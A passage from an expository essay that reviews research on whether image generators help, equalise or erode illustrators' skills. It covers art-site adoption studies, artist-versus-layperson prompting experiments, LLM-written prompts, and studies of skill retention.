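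The AI changed people's ranking and also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker people by about 59%. The same could be true of illustrators. But Riedl and Weidmann could separate talent from luck because their questions had correct answers and each person answered several in each condition. In the second row of the table above, the correlation between drawing ability and skill with a generator works out at about 0.30. If that row is right, skill with a generator is less closely related to drawing ability than skill with a chatbot is to the ability to answer questions alone.

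These results don't show that learning to draw is useless to someone with a generator. Everyone in Chen and colleagues' experiment had some training or experience, so the correlation only describes differences among artists. Eisenmann and colleagues found that artists still did better than laypeople when both used the same generator.

### Four million pictures on an art-sharing site

*Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) followed more than 50,000 users of one of the largest art-sharing websites, who had posted over 4 million works. About 5,800 of them were known to have adopted a generator between January 2022 and June 2023. Unlike an afternoon's experiment, a study like this can show what happens once artists have had months to get used to a tool.

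Users posted 50% more works in the month they adopted a generator and twice their earlier output the month after. The average user posted about 7 extra works in the first month and 15 in the second. The paper also gives a figure of 25%. According to a summary on Boston University's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* page, the figures are consistent because output doubles at first and then settles at about 25% above its old level.

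Other users also marked the pictures as favourites more often. Before adoption, about 2% of views led to a favourite. Six months later the rate was 3%, a 50% increase.

To measure novelty, Zhou and Lee used one program to describe each picture in words and another to turn the description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar subjects. A picture's content novelty is the distance between its numbers and those of earlier works on the site. They measured visual novelty in the same way, but from the images themselves. Average content novelty fell after adoption, meaning that adopters' subjects were becoming more alike on the whole. Peak content novelty rose, meaning that there were a few more outliers, though the rise was only marginally significant. Average and peak visual novelty both fell as adopters' styles converged.

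Adopters who did find more unusual subjects tended to earn more favourites per view. Zhou and Lee suggest that having ideas and filtering the results may become the main skills, rather than "pure mechanical skill". Chen and colleagues concluded something similar from their correlations. But the website shows only the works people chose to post. In Dolan's (2024) *Artificial intelligence and the emergence of “generative synesthesia”*, Zhou says that the researchers didn't observe how anyone worked, and that some users may have been generating generic pictures indiscriminately while others had elaborate methods.

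Zhou and Lee could not assign generators at random, so they used a version of difference-in-differences. They dated each person's adoption from the first work that carried a tag such as "Midjourney", mentioned AI in its title or appeared in one of the site's AI art groups. They then compared the change in that person's posting from that date with the change over the same months among people who never adopted a generator or had not yet done so. This accounts for permanent differences, such as adopters always having been more prolific, and for changes that affect everyone, such as people posting more in the winter.

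It is harder to account for people who adopt a generator just when their work was about to change anyway. Zhou and Lee call this the "spark of inspiration" problem. Someone who regains their enthusiasm after a dull year may try the new tool and post twice as much, but would have posted more even without it. Zhou and Lee tested for this in several ways, including with a comparison group weighted to match the adopters' past behaviour, and concluded that it doesn't drive their results. Such checks work well for trends that were visible beforehand, but less well for enthusiasm that starts in the same month as the first AI picture.

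The favourites could have a similar explanation. Some adopters posted in AI art groups, whose members presumably like AI art, so these adopters may have found a friendlier audience without making better pictures. Adopters who got little response may also have stopped posting, which would leave the more successful ones in the figures for month six.

Generators also affected artists who didn't use them, so the comparison group has a problem too. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that launched an image generator in November 2022 and by default let artists' work be used to train AI. Digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works, compared with people who posted handmade crafts. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports a similar pattern on two Chinese sites: creators became less active on Lofter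 after it launched a generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art.

A difference-in-differences estimate counts any fall in non-adopters' output as a gain for adopters. If non-adopters posted 21% less and adopters posted as much as before, adopters would appear to have gained 27% (1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27), about the same as Zhou and Lee's long-run increase. Their site may not have had such a fall, and a gradual withdrawal of other artists couldn't explain why adopters' output jumped in the same months that they adopted the generator. That jump is therefore more convincing than the lasting 25% increase.

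The rise in favourites is a rough measure of assisted gain, since it compares people's work before and after they had the tool. It is rough because their later posts may mix generated pictures with drawn ones, and because a favourite is one click by a stranger. There is no score for the generator alone and no test of drawing without it. The extra output doesn't fit any of the four measures, because someone who posts 15 more pictures a month may have drawn them faster or may have generated them from prompts.

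### New ideas, or just more pictures?

Peak novelty may also have risen simply because adopters posted more pictures, which gave them more chances to post an unusual one. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tested for this with 31,076 creators who posted digital art between August 2021 and December 2023. They matched adopters with non-adopters who had posted about as often and been about as prominent before Midjourney came out.

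The researchers again had a program describe each picture, but this time they reduced the description to five numbers, which place the picture as a point in a five-dimensional space. They counted the outermost points as new ideas, because those pictures' subjects lie furthest from everything else. In two dimensions, the points would be like pins in a board, and the outermost ones would be those touched by a rubber band stretched around them all. The researchers started with more than 21,000 historical paintings already in the space, so that long-established subjects such as the still life wouldn't count as new.

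After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, adopters began to produce more of these outermost pictures than non-adopters. Midjourney's release in February had made no immediate difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that open models helped because users could retrain them on unusual subjects and guide them with add-ons such as ControlNet. That explanation would fit the difference in control between a prompt alone and the other methods, but only the timing supports it, and everyone's tools improved during those months.

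To remove the advantage of volume, the researchers then randomly discarded about 48% of the adopters' pictures, so that both groups had the same number. Counting all their pictures, adopters had produced 2.2% more new ideas than non-adopters, but with equal numbers they produced 2.1% fewer. Each of their pictures was slightly less likely to contain a new idea, and they produced more new ideas overall because they made many more pictures.

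Zhou and colleagues call the gain from making more pictures a productivity effect, and the lower rate of new ideas per picture a dilution effect. They also looked for a "human-AI effect", in which working with the generator leads people to ideas that greater output alone can't explain, but found no evidence of one. The dilution didn't affect every creator. Those who had explored widely before adopting a generator hardly increased their output, and the researchers think they may have stayed as deliberate as before. The big increases in output came from those who had explored least.

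The new ideas also came from more people. Before generators, the most inventive tenth of adopters made nearly 35% of the outermost pictures. Their share rose after Midjourney's release, then fell to about 23% by the end of 2023. Among non-adopters, the top tenth's share stayed above 30% throughout. The change among adopters resembles the weaker link between old and new rankings in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and is ambiguous in the same way. Contributions from people below the top fifth looked mostly like one-off finds, so the new ideas may have come from more people because more people got lucky.

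The study measures what pictures show, not how well they were made. A master's drawing of an old woman mending a net would get nearly the same description as a beginner's, so the study would place both at nearly the same point. The researchers did this to keep the generator's visual polish out of the measurement. Their study can therefore detect a gain in conceptual skill but not in execution. Its measure of conceptual skill is also narrow. A new subject isn't necessarily a good one, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a valuable combination of familiar things, such as Picasso's use of African art, might not count as new. They describe their findings as suggestive rather than proof of cause and effect, and note that the website caters to hobbyists more than professionals.

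### Hand-made work after trying a generator

In *Van Gogh in the Chip*, Fang, Mou and Qian (2025) analysed 415,906 paintings by 3,355 artists on a website that sells digital art and requires sellers to disclose AI use. They focused on works the artists said they had made themselves, without AI. After artists had tried AI tools, these works scored higher for beauty and creativity and sold more copies at higher prices.

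This is the closest any of the website studies comes to showing retained gain, and on its face it suggests that using a generator taught people something. However, software assigned the scores, and the artists chose when to try AI. An ambitious artist who is already improving might well try a new tool, buy a better tablet and take a course in the same year. Some sellers may also have passed off assisted pictures as their own work, although the researchers took steps to check the disclosures.

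Their later account, published in HKU Bulletin in May 2026, is more cautious. It described results from the same number of paintings and artists, but this time AI use was associated with more creative subjects in the hand-made work and not with a more creative style. It didn't lead to higher prices either. Buyers paid for the artist's reputation and for a radically different visual style, and AI use had no effect on how different the style was. Artists may therefore have found new things to draw without learning to draw them any better, but the study can't confirm or rule this out because it compared people who chose to try AI with people who didn't.

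## Does artistic training still help when the machine draws?

Chen and colleagues tested only people who could already draw. Measuring how much training helps someone use a generator also requires testing people without that training. Eisenmann and colleagues had 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople use the same generator. The artists had worked in visual art for 22 years on average, and 47 of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. Well-educated people may write better descriptions regardless of artistic training, so the researchers recruited laypeople to match the artists' education and their mix of native and non-native English speakers.

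Each participant saw eight reference pictures and had two minutes per picture to write a prompt of at most 30 words. The generator, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, made four versions, and the participant picked one. For the first four references, participants tried to copy the picture as closely as possible. For the other four, they tried to make a picture that differed as much as possible in both content and look. The researchers had fixed the opening words of the prompt in this second task, which made it harder. Someone shown a photo of a grey Mini Cooper might have to start by asking for one, then use the remaining words to make the result different.

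### Scoring the likeness

A program did the marking with CLIP, the network that programmers once used to guide early generators. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content and style get similar lists. The program compares two lists, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the first number measures how much a picture looks like a harbour and the second how much it looks like an ink drawing. (No single number in CLIP has such a clear meaning.) The reference picture gets (3, 4) and a copy gets (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has a length of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. A harbour photograph that looks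 nothing like an ink drawing gets (5, 0) and scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60.

Artists scored about 0.9 at copying, and laypeople scored 0.03 lower. The other task was to depart from the reference, so lower scores were better, and artists scored 0.02 lower than laypeople. Eisenmann and colleagues call these gaps "not very large", but most participants' averages were close together, so the copying gap is roughly three quarters of the typical spread between people, and the other gap is a little under half. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random artist would beat a random layperson about seven times in ten at copying and six times in ten at departing from the reference. Artists had a real advantage, though many laypeople did better than many artists.

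The artists had also used generative AI more, rating their experience at 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.04 for the laypeople. This doesn't explain their advantage, because prior experience made no reliable difference to the scores. Knowing about pictures seems to have helped more than knowing about generators, although one question with four possible answers measures knowledge of generators only crudely.

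Artists were no better than laypeople at choosing the best of the four versions. This is only weak evidence that a trained eye doesn't help with selection, because the versions were nearly alike. Their average similarity to one another was 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the other. Artists might do much better than laypeople when choosing from a larger and more varied set of images.

The artists' prompts were longer and more likely to name a style, and both habits were associated with better scores. Describing objects and colours was riskier, since a wrong detail could spoil the likeness. If the artists' only advantage were this vocabulary, a layperson could quickly learn much of it from a glossary, without learning to draw. Kozbelt's account of how artists see suggests that they would also notice which features of a picture are worth including in the 30 words. The experiment can't separate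 these two skills, because each score reflects both how well people looked at the picture and how well they described it. Giving half the laypeople a glossary would have been an easy way to test how much the vocabulary mattered.

### A language model writes the prompts

Eisenmann and colleagues also gave the test to OpenAI's GPT-4o. From each reference picture, it wrote ten prompts of up to 30 words, which went into the same image generator. When the task was to copy the reference, its prompts did about as well as the artists' and scored 0.04 higher than the laypeople's. When the task was to depart from the reference, they scored 0.05 higher than the artists' average and 0.07 higher than the laypeople's.

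The artists' knowledge did carry over to the new tool, but a machine could supply much the same knowledge. The scores for GPT-4o's prompts are close to what machine-only output would get, so comparing people's scores with them estimates the human contribution. For the average artist, that contribution was about zero when copying and negative when departing from the original, while for the average layperson it was negative in both tasks.

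The best pictures in each task all came from people. Eisenmann and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that GPT-4o had not overtaken the strongest humans, but people wrote 99 prompts for each reference and GPT-4o wrote only ten. If all 109 prompts had been equally good on average and equally varied, a person would still have written the best one about 91% of the time. A better argument for the artists is that their pictures varied more as a group than GPT-4o's. Distance from a reference is also a poor measure of quality, because a picture can differ greatly from its reference and still be dull.

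GPT-4o also had the advantage of seeing the target, which it wouldn't have in most illustration work. An illustrator who has only imagined the old woman on the harbour wall has to describe her to the model, and describing images is the skill the model was supposed to replace. *Artly* (2026), a study of a tool that gives digital artists AI feedback on their drawings, similarly found that the tags artists used to specify the styles they were aiming for weren't expressive enough for experts. The researchers expect this problem to persist even as models improve, since an expert's exact intention is "internal to the user, not to the model".

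### When people judge the pictures

Professional artists have done better with human judges than they did with CLIP. In *Beyond the Brush*, Seli, Ragnhildstveit and colleagues (2025) gave DALL-E 3 prompts from professional artists, novice artists and ChatGPT-4, and asked 299 people to rate the creativity of the results. The professionals came first, ChatGPT-4 second and the novices last. Florida Tech's *Humans Versus AI*, a short summary of the study, gives "An apple bigger than New York City" as an example of a prompt. Thinking of an apple that size takes no drawing skill, and DALL-E did all the drawing, so the professionals' lead must have come from their ideas or how they worded them. The prompts ranked in the same order when the researchers measured how far apart in meaning their words were.

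The chatbot ranked between professionals and novices, which fits Eisenmann's finding that a language model can do better than people with little training. That ranking doesn't fit Eisenmann's other finding, that GPT-4o beat the average artist at being different, most likely because Seli's judges rated creativity while CLIP measured only distance.

Being a creative person helps only a little. In *Using AI to Generate Visual Art*, Orwig, Bellaiche and colleagues (2026) gave people two standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas. They also asked them to write sets of words for an imaginary art generator, then entered those words into DALL-E. People who scored higher on one test, which measures how unrelated a person's chosen words are, tended to get more creative pictures, but the effect was small.

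Rondini and colleagues compared generated drawings with ones made by hand by 27 visual artists, mostly young and with about six years of practice, and 26 non-artists of about the same age. Each participant had two minutes to draw an idea suggested by an abstract shape. The researchers then trained a version of Stable Diffusion on these drawings with LoRA, so that its pictures would look hand-drawn too, and guided it with the same shapes through ControlNet. For half of the generated pictures, the prompt included an idea picked at random from the participants' lists, such as "whale" or "camping tent". For the rest, the prompt was only a request for a drawing.

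The researchers showed 1,000 of the pictures to 255 judges without telling them where the pictures came from. The judges rated how much they liked each picture, how vivid, original and attractive it was, and how curious it made them. The researchers combined these ratings into a single creativity score, and the artists' drawings scored highest.

| Comparison | Gap in creativity score |
|---|---|
| Artists over non-artists | 0.42 |
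| Artists over the generator with a human idea | 0.51 |
| Artists over the generator without one | 0.97 |
| Non-artists over the generator with a human idea | 0.09 (could be chance) |

Adding a human idea, often just a word, made a difference of 0.46 points (the third gap minus the second), slightly more than the gap between artists and non-artists. A generator given a person's idea drew about as creatively as an untrained person drawing in pencil for two minutes.

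None of these artists used the generator, so the study can't show whether their training would have helped them with it. The researchers also mixed the artists' ideas with the non-artists', although comparing the two would have been a good way to test conceptual skill without drawing. A word is also a poor record of a visual idea. Someone who sees a whale in a particular curve has thought about where its back goes and how the curve becomes a tail, and the word "whale" includes none of that. Both versions of the prompt also asked for a children's drawing, which further handicapped the generator.

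Rondini and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the same pictures. Like the human judges, it ranked the unguided generator last, but its scores were higher throughout and showed no significant difference overall between human and generated drawings. Experiments that use a language model as the judge may therefore miss differences that people notice.

### When the generator improves

If better generators require less guidance, an artist's advantage in describing pictures should shrink as the technology improves. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested how much people's prompts still matter after an upgrade, using two experiments with members of the public. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to copy a picture. In the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as a request from a family brewery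 in Vermont for a logo with a pine tree, hops and barley. Everyone wrote at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which.

People with the newer model got better pictures and also wrote prompts about a quarter longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them through DALL-E 3. If $Q$ is the quality of the pictures, the total gain splits in two:

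$$\begin{aligned} \text{total gain} ={}& \big[Q(\text{new model, old prompts}) - Q(\text{old model, old prompts})\big] \\ &+ \big[Q(\text{new model, new prompts}) - Q(\text{new model, old prompts})\big] \end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the model's own contribution, and the second is what people add by changing their prompts. In the copying task, the total gain was 0.0164 on the CLIP scale, with about 51% from the model and about 48% from the changed prompts. (Eisenmann's artists outscored laypeople by nearly twice that total, though with different pictures and a different generator.) For logos, about 93% of the gain came from the model and only 7% from the prompts, and that 7% could be chance.

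The longer prompts did no better than the original ones when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2. The extra description had helped only when the generator could act on it. So a better generator doesn't necessarily make an artist's knowledge less useful, because it may be able to follow instructions about light or composition that an older one would have ignored.

The logo result seems to leave much less for a knowledgeable person to do, but the way the logos were judged may partly explain this. A language model judged them in nearly 21 million paired comparisons, and Rondini's experience with GPT-4o is a reason to be cautious about this method. The researchers had tried human judges, who often disagreed with one another. The judging also rewarded whichever logo suited the brief better, whether or not it matched what the designer had in mind. A designer who had pictured the pine growing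 out of a hop cone would get no extra credit for achieving exactly that.

A third group in each experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts. In the copying task, the rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the newer model. For logos, it made no reliable difference. GPT-4o had done well at copying in Eisenmann's experiment because it was given the reference picture. In this copying task, GPT-4 had only the person's words and often added details that didn't belong. A language model can replace an artist's skill at description much more easily when it has the intended picture to work from.

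The upgrade also narrowed the spread of results. In both tasks, the weakest pictures gained at least twice as much as the best ones. Jahani and colleagues had predicted this with a simple model of a task that has a perfect answer, where a user keeps refining a prompt until further effort isn't worthwhile. The quality they reach is

$$Q^* = 1 - \frac{k}{\theta s}$$

where 1 is a perfect copy, $\theta$ is the power of the generator, $s$ is the user's skill at prompting and $k$ is the cost of effort. Take $k$ = 0.05 and two users with skills of 0.25 and 1. With a generator of power 0.5 they reach 0.60 and 0.90. Doubling the power to 1 takes them to 0.80 and 0.95, so the gap between them falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The skilled user is still ahead, but has less room to improve. The experiments ranked pictures rather than people, however, and didn't identify anyone with artistic training, so they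 can't show that artists in particular lose their lead.

### Whether novices catch up

A generator narrows the gap between novices and experts only if it helps the novices more. In the notation used earlier for unaided ability (H) and assisted output (HA), with $e$ for the expert and $n$ for the novice,

$$(H_e - H_n) - (HA_e - HA_n) = (HA_n - H_n) - (HA_e - H_e)$$

The left side is the fall in the gap, and the right side is the novice's assisted gain minus the expert's. In the earlier invented example, the illustrator and the beginner started 50 points apart and ended 20 apart, because the beginner gained 38 points and the illustrator 8. Testing this properly requires measuring both novices and experts, with and without the tool. Neither experiment can test it, because Eisenmann's participants never drew by hand and Rondini's never used the generator.

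Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, compared design students with students of other subjects at the same university on graphic design tasks, with and without generative AI. They separated coming up with ideas from carrying one out. AI made both groups' ideas much more creative. At the second stage, it still improved the other students' work, but design students who used it took 57% longer than those who didn't, and their designs were no more creative. In a second experiment, with professional designers, a real commission and a newer model, AI again helped experts with ideas but slowed them down afterwards.

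Videos showed the experts revising and redoing much more of their work. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the Einstellung effect, in which a well-practised method stops people from seeing a better one. Expert chess players, for example, often miss a checkmate in three moves because they recognise a familiar one in five. In Bauer College's *The Art of AI*, Hou says that designers have years of training in making a piece of work, but the AI uses different techniques, so "it can become burdensome to revise what AI made". Experts may also see more that needs revising. An illustrator might spend time fixing a net that hangs from nothing, which a beginner might not notice.

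A much smaller study from October 2026, *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, points the same way. It tested an AI-assisted image editor on six professionals and six people of intermediate skill. On average, the intermediates' reported mental effort fell from 4.5 to 2.5, while the professionals' rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.8. The professionals already found the job easy, so the tool could save them little effort. The study had only twelve participants, so this is weak evidence at most.

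The evidence from architecture is weaker than it looks. In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 36 students sketch a laboratory building for half an hour and then revise the sketch for another half hour. During the revision, half used DALL-E 3 for inspiration and half looked at real buildings on the website ArchDaily. Overall, the two groups' designs didn't differ significantly. Among students whose first sketches had scored below the median, those who used DALL-E 3 produced better revisions, but there was no such difference among the rest.

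Eight judges marked the sketches, and they agreed so little that most of the variation in the averaged marks was noise. The researchers also used those marks to decide who counted as a novice. They ran the same kind of test on four outcomes, and only this one reached significance, at p = 0.046. If the tool had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would reach significance about 19% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the result exploratory. The students drew both sketches by hand on a tablet, so any gain among novices must have come from having generated pictures to look at, not from the machine taking over the drawing.

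The students' general confidence in their creativity, measured by statements such as "I have a good imagination", fell slightly with DALL-E 3 and rose with ArchDaily. The difference was about half a standard deviation, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a large one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the students may have compared themselves with the machine, or no longer felt that the ideas were theirs. Some may also have been frustrated with it. One student wrote "you failed. Try again" in a prompt complaining that there was grass on the roof again.

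Generators probably narrow the gap between novices and experts, and Hou's experiments are the best evidence for this. The gap narrows mainly in execution, where novices get the most help and experts may get none. Differences in what people know about pictures persist more, as Seli's professionals and Eisenmann's artists showed. This also fits the fall in correlation that Chen and colleagues found among artists, all of whom had spent time learning how pictures work. A generator makes up for a layperson's inability to draw, but not for their lack of that knowledge.

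### Tests with newer generators

Eisenmann and Rondini used versions of Stable Diffusion XL from 2023, and DALL-E 3 dates from the same year. No published experiment seems to have compared artists with laypeople on a generator from 2026, and it is hard to guess what one would find. Allowing more than 30 words and two minutes would let artists use more of what they know, but would also give laypeople time to fix their mistakes. Current generators also accept sketches, and artists should have a much larger advantage over laypeople when sketching than when writing prompts.

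Users of newer models are still limited by their vocabulary. *OnomaCompass* (2026) asked people to create textures with Google's Nano Banana. Participants praised its control over detail when they could say clearly what they wanted, but some felt that prompting "can only express what is already in my head" and couldn't create textures they had no words for.

The closest thing to a test of automated prompting with a current generator had no human participants. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty, such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. GPT-Image-2.5 met every hard requirement in 14.9% of the tasks the researchers could score. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, the figure rose to 33.0%. The scoring measures how well images follow exact instructions and ignores beauty, but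 the result shows that a language model can now supply much of what a careful prompt writer would.

Rewriting the prompt helped enormously when the picture depended on a calculation, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, because the language model could do the sum and spell out the answer. But on tasks about space and perspective, the share of pictures that met every requirement fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Perspective is among the first things an art student learns to check. Someone who can see that the harbour wall and the boat have different vanishing points, and can draw the correct lines for the generator to follow, still adds something that a better-worded prompt doesn't.

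## What can people still draw when the tool is taken away?

People who can draw in correct perspective probably learned to do it by drawing. Researchers have hardly measured whether people keep or develop such skills while a generator does their drawing. They would have to test how well people draw by hand, let them use a generator for weeks or months, then take it away and test them again. Only one study seems to have done all of this, and its participants were children.

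*Generative adversarial network-based creative synthesis and AI art creation* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) followed 120 Chinese children aged 6 to 14 through a 12-week art course with two 90-minute lessons a week. Half worked only by hand. The other half had the same lessons but also used a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator that diffusion models displaced. Each child in this group drew a sketch, received six variations on it from the generator, then chose among them and reworked the ideas. Within a week of the course ending, these children made another picture entirely by hand. Three judges scored the pictures out of 100 without knowing who had made them.

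| Group | Before, by hand | After, with the generator | After, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 66.15 | 84.36 | 76.84 |
| Hand only | 65.97 | – | 66.28 |

The children who had used the generator kept a gain of nearly 11 points without it. But the other group improved by only a third of a point after 36 hours of art lessons, so either the lessons taught them almost nothing or something is wrong with the scores. The paper also has errors. It gives the children's average age as just under 8, but its figures for three age bands imply nearly 10. It reports an effect size of 0.68 for the assisted pictures, but the averages and spreads it gives for them imply one above 4.

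The researchers didn't assign the children at random either, and they caution against reading the results as cause and effect. Only 12 of the 100 points were for line and shape. Even if the gain is real, we can't infer from it what happens to someone who only types prompts, because these children started from their own sketches and treated the generated pictures as suggestions.

### Art courses that kept the tool

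*Assessment Equity of Creativity in AI-Assisted Art Production* (Alghamdi, 2026), a 13-week study of art students in Saudi Arabia, didn't test how well the students who used AI could draw without it. The study compared 40 women on a colour course at Umm Al-Qura University in Makkah. Twenty designed a picture of Saudi life and crafts and painted it in acrylic. The other twenty wrote prompts, printed the generated pictures as black outlines, and painted over those by hand.

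Judges who didn't know which method a student had used gave the AI group slightly higher marks for ideas, 5.25 out of 6 against 4.80 for the other group. The paper reports this difference as significant at p = 0.050 using two-sided tests, but that figure fits a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.10. A separate comparison of grades did favour the AI group on ideas, with 12 students rated excellent against 4. The groups didn't differ significantly on composition, colour or finish.

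Alghamdi concludes that using AI for ideas doesn't appear to compromise students' technical skills. The marks for line can't support that, because the generator drew the AI group's outlines. The marks for colour are better evidence, since both groups painted by hand. But nobody tested the students beforehand, and students joined the AI group if they had a laptop and agreed to use AI. A fair test would have been to have all forty students draw and paint on a blank canvas, without AI, in week 14.

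*Generative AI in creative education*, a study of university art and design courses, adjusted for students' earlier marks and found no stable link between using AI and either final marks or improvement. Students who relied more visibly on generated content tended to get lower marks for authorship. The final marks cover work that students made with AI, so an unchanged mark could hide a decline in what a student can do alone.

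Another experiment compared drawing with and without help, but didn't test how well people could draw unaided afterward. In *AIfred*, Orlando, Groshev and Castelló Ferrer (2026) asked 36 people to draw a car, a motorbike, a lion or an elephant without help. They then drew with help from ChatGPT and from Alfred, a robot arm that projects reference pictures and tutorials onto the paper. Three art and design professors ranked each person's drawings. The unaided drawing came last in 31 cases and never came first, while the one made with Alfred came first in 33. But everyone had drawn unaided first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The experiment ended with an unaided test in mathematics rather than drawing.

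### Evidence from other skills

The best comparable experiment is about writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and barred the rest from using it. About a week later, all but a few students returned to take a test and write another essay on the same subject, without any help.

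On average, students who had been free to use AI were not worse off when the tool was taken away. They did 0.27 standard deviations better on the first test and were still ahead by the same amount a week later. Their unaided essays were also better in style and relevance, although the gain in overall quality could be due to chance.

The researchers then used the chat logs to separate students who had asked the AI to explain things from those who had asked it to write for them. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the overall quality of each group's essays compared with that of students who had no AI.

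| Main use of AI | First essay, AI available | Second essay, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining ideas | 0.05 | 0.22 (could be chance) |
| Producing text | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Students who had the AI write for them handed in much better essays, then wrote no better than the control group once they were on their own. Those who used it for explanations gained little at first but seem to have been ahead later. This comparison is much weaker than the randomised one, because students chose how to use the AI and the two groups probably had only about 35 and 23 members. It also doesn't show that students lost skill, because those who had the AI write for them later wrote about as well unaided as students who never had AI, and 35 minutes is too short to forget how to write.

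I would be wrong to expect the same numbers for drawing, but the difference between the two uses should carry over.

A drawing student can ask a chatbot why a forearm looks too short, or ask a generator for a finished forearm. The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading, which helps someone who has to learn about gene editing, but reading about forearms does much less to improve a student's ability to draw them.

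Experiments on other tasks show how poorly assisted results predict unaided ones:

- In a board game, players with AI help finished with 27 of the 64 discs against 22 for players without it, according to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026). In later games without help, the difference was a quarter of a disc and could be chance.
- People who solved logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) improved whether or not they had AI. Those with cheap access to it seem to have improved less than those with none, but the evidence for a difference is weak.
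- In the mathematics part of the Alfred experiment, people practised about equally well with either system. Without help, those who had used Alfred scored 7.0 out of 10 and those who had used ChatGPT scored 4.4. Orlando and colleagues credit the projection onto the desk, but they had also set up Alfred to give hints instead of answers, which could explain the result.

In a medical experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed cancer from images, some with AI help on the first 15 cases. On later cases without AI, those who had been helped were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for those who had never had help. Diagnosing from images is closer to drawing than essay writing is, because it trains people to notice things in pictures. The result suggests that a good system could teach an illustrator to see faults, though not to correct them by hand.

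The best-known evidence of loss among experts is also medical. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to this evidence: there were only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures didn't fall significantly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments in which people did worse without help after using AI, and concludes that these experiments don't establish lasting loss of skill.

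### How drawing skill could fade

The simplest reason to expect deskilling is lack of practice. Someone drawing the old woman on the harbour wall by hand makes hundreds of small decisions about where a line should go, and sees within seconds whether each was right. In an hour with a generator, they might compare forty finished pictures without drawing a line. They get plenty of practice at judging pictures but none at drawing them. A beginner who works this way never develops the skill, while an experienced illustrator may only get rusty.

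Sketching is also a way of thinking. The philosopher Donald Schön used the term "reflection-in-action" for the way designers make a move, notice something they hadn't planned, and respond to it. An illustrator might draw the net too large by accident, see that it makes the woman look trapped, and change the picture accordingly. A generator produces accidents too, but it finishes the whole picture before the user can respond to them. If Kozbelt was right that artists learn to see by planning and making pictures, people who stop sketching could also lose some of their ability to judge what the generator makes.

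That would create a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automate the routine work and leave an operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. The operator needs more skill than before, because the failures are the difficult cases, but gets less practice because the machine does everything else. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant may be relying on skills they learned by running it manually, which the next generation won't have.

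An illustrator who steps in only when the generator gets the perspective wrong is in much the same position. As generators improve, these corrections become rarer and harder. The analogy is weaker for people who don't need to make corrections, because a bad picture is seldom an emergency and they can usually generate another.

### Why it might not

Many people who use generators couldn't draw to begin with. Coulson had gone for years without drawing his comic, so if he still can't draw, he is no worse off for using the generator unless he would otherwise have learned to.

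People with some skill may also attempt more. *The impact of AI-based painting technology on children’s creative thinking* cites studies in which children using AI painting tools chose more varied subjects and produced more work than they did on paper. This could improve their ideas, but producing more pictures doesn't necessarily mean drawing more. The artists in Chen, Gong and colleagues' experiment finished 24 minutes sooner with a generator. They could stay in practice if they spent that time drawing in a sketchbook, but not if they spent it generating another picture.

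The most convincing argument for generators is that they can supply material to draw from. A student who wants to practise drawing a harbour wall seen from below in evening light can generate twenty examples in a few minutes and copy them in pencil. But a photograph is safer for learning perspective, because a generated wall may have two vanishing points where it should have one, and a beginner would learn the mistake.

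*Interactive Drawing Guidance for Anime Illustrations with Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a tool that puts a faint guide sketch under the user's own lines and updates it as they draw. Users still practise moving the pen, but they may be tracing the model's proportions instead of working them out themselves. They drew first without guidance and then with it, so the comparison measures how much they improved while the tool was helping them.

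### A tool that only comments

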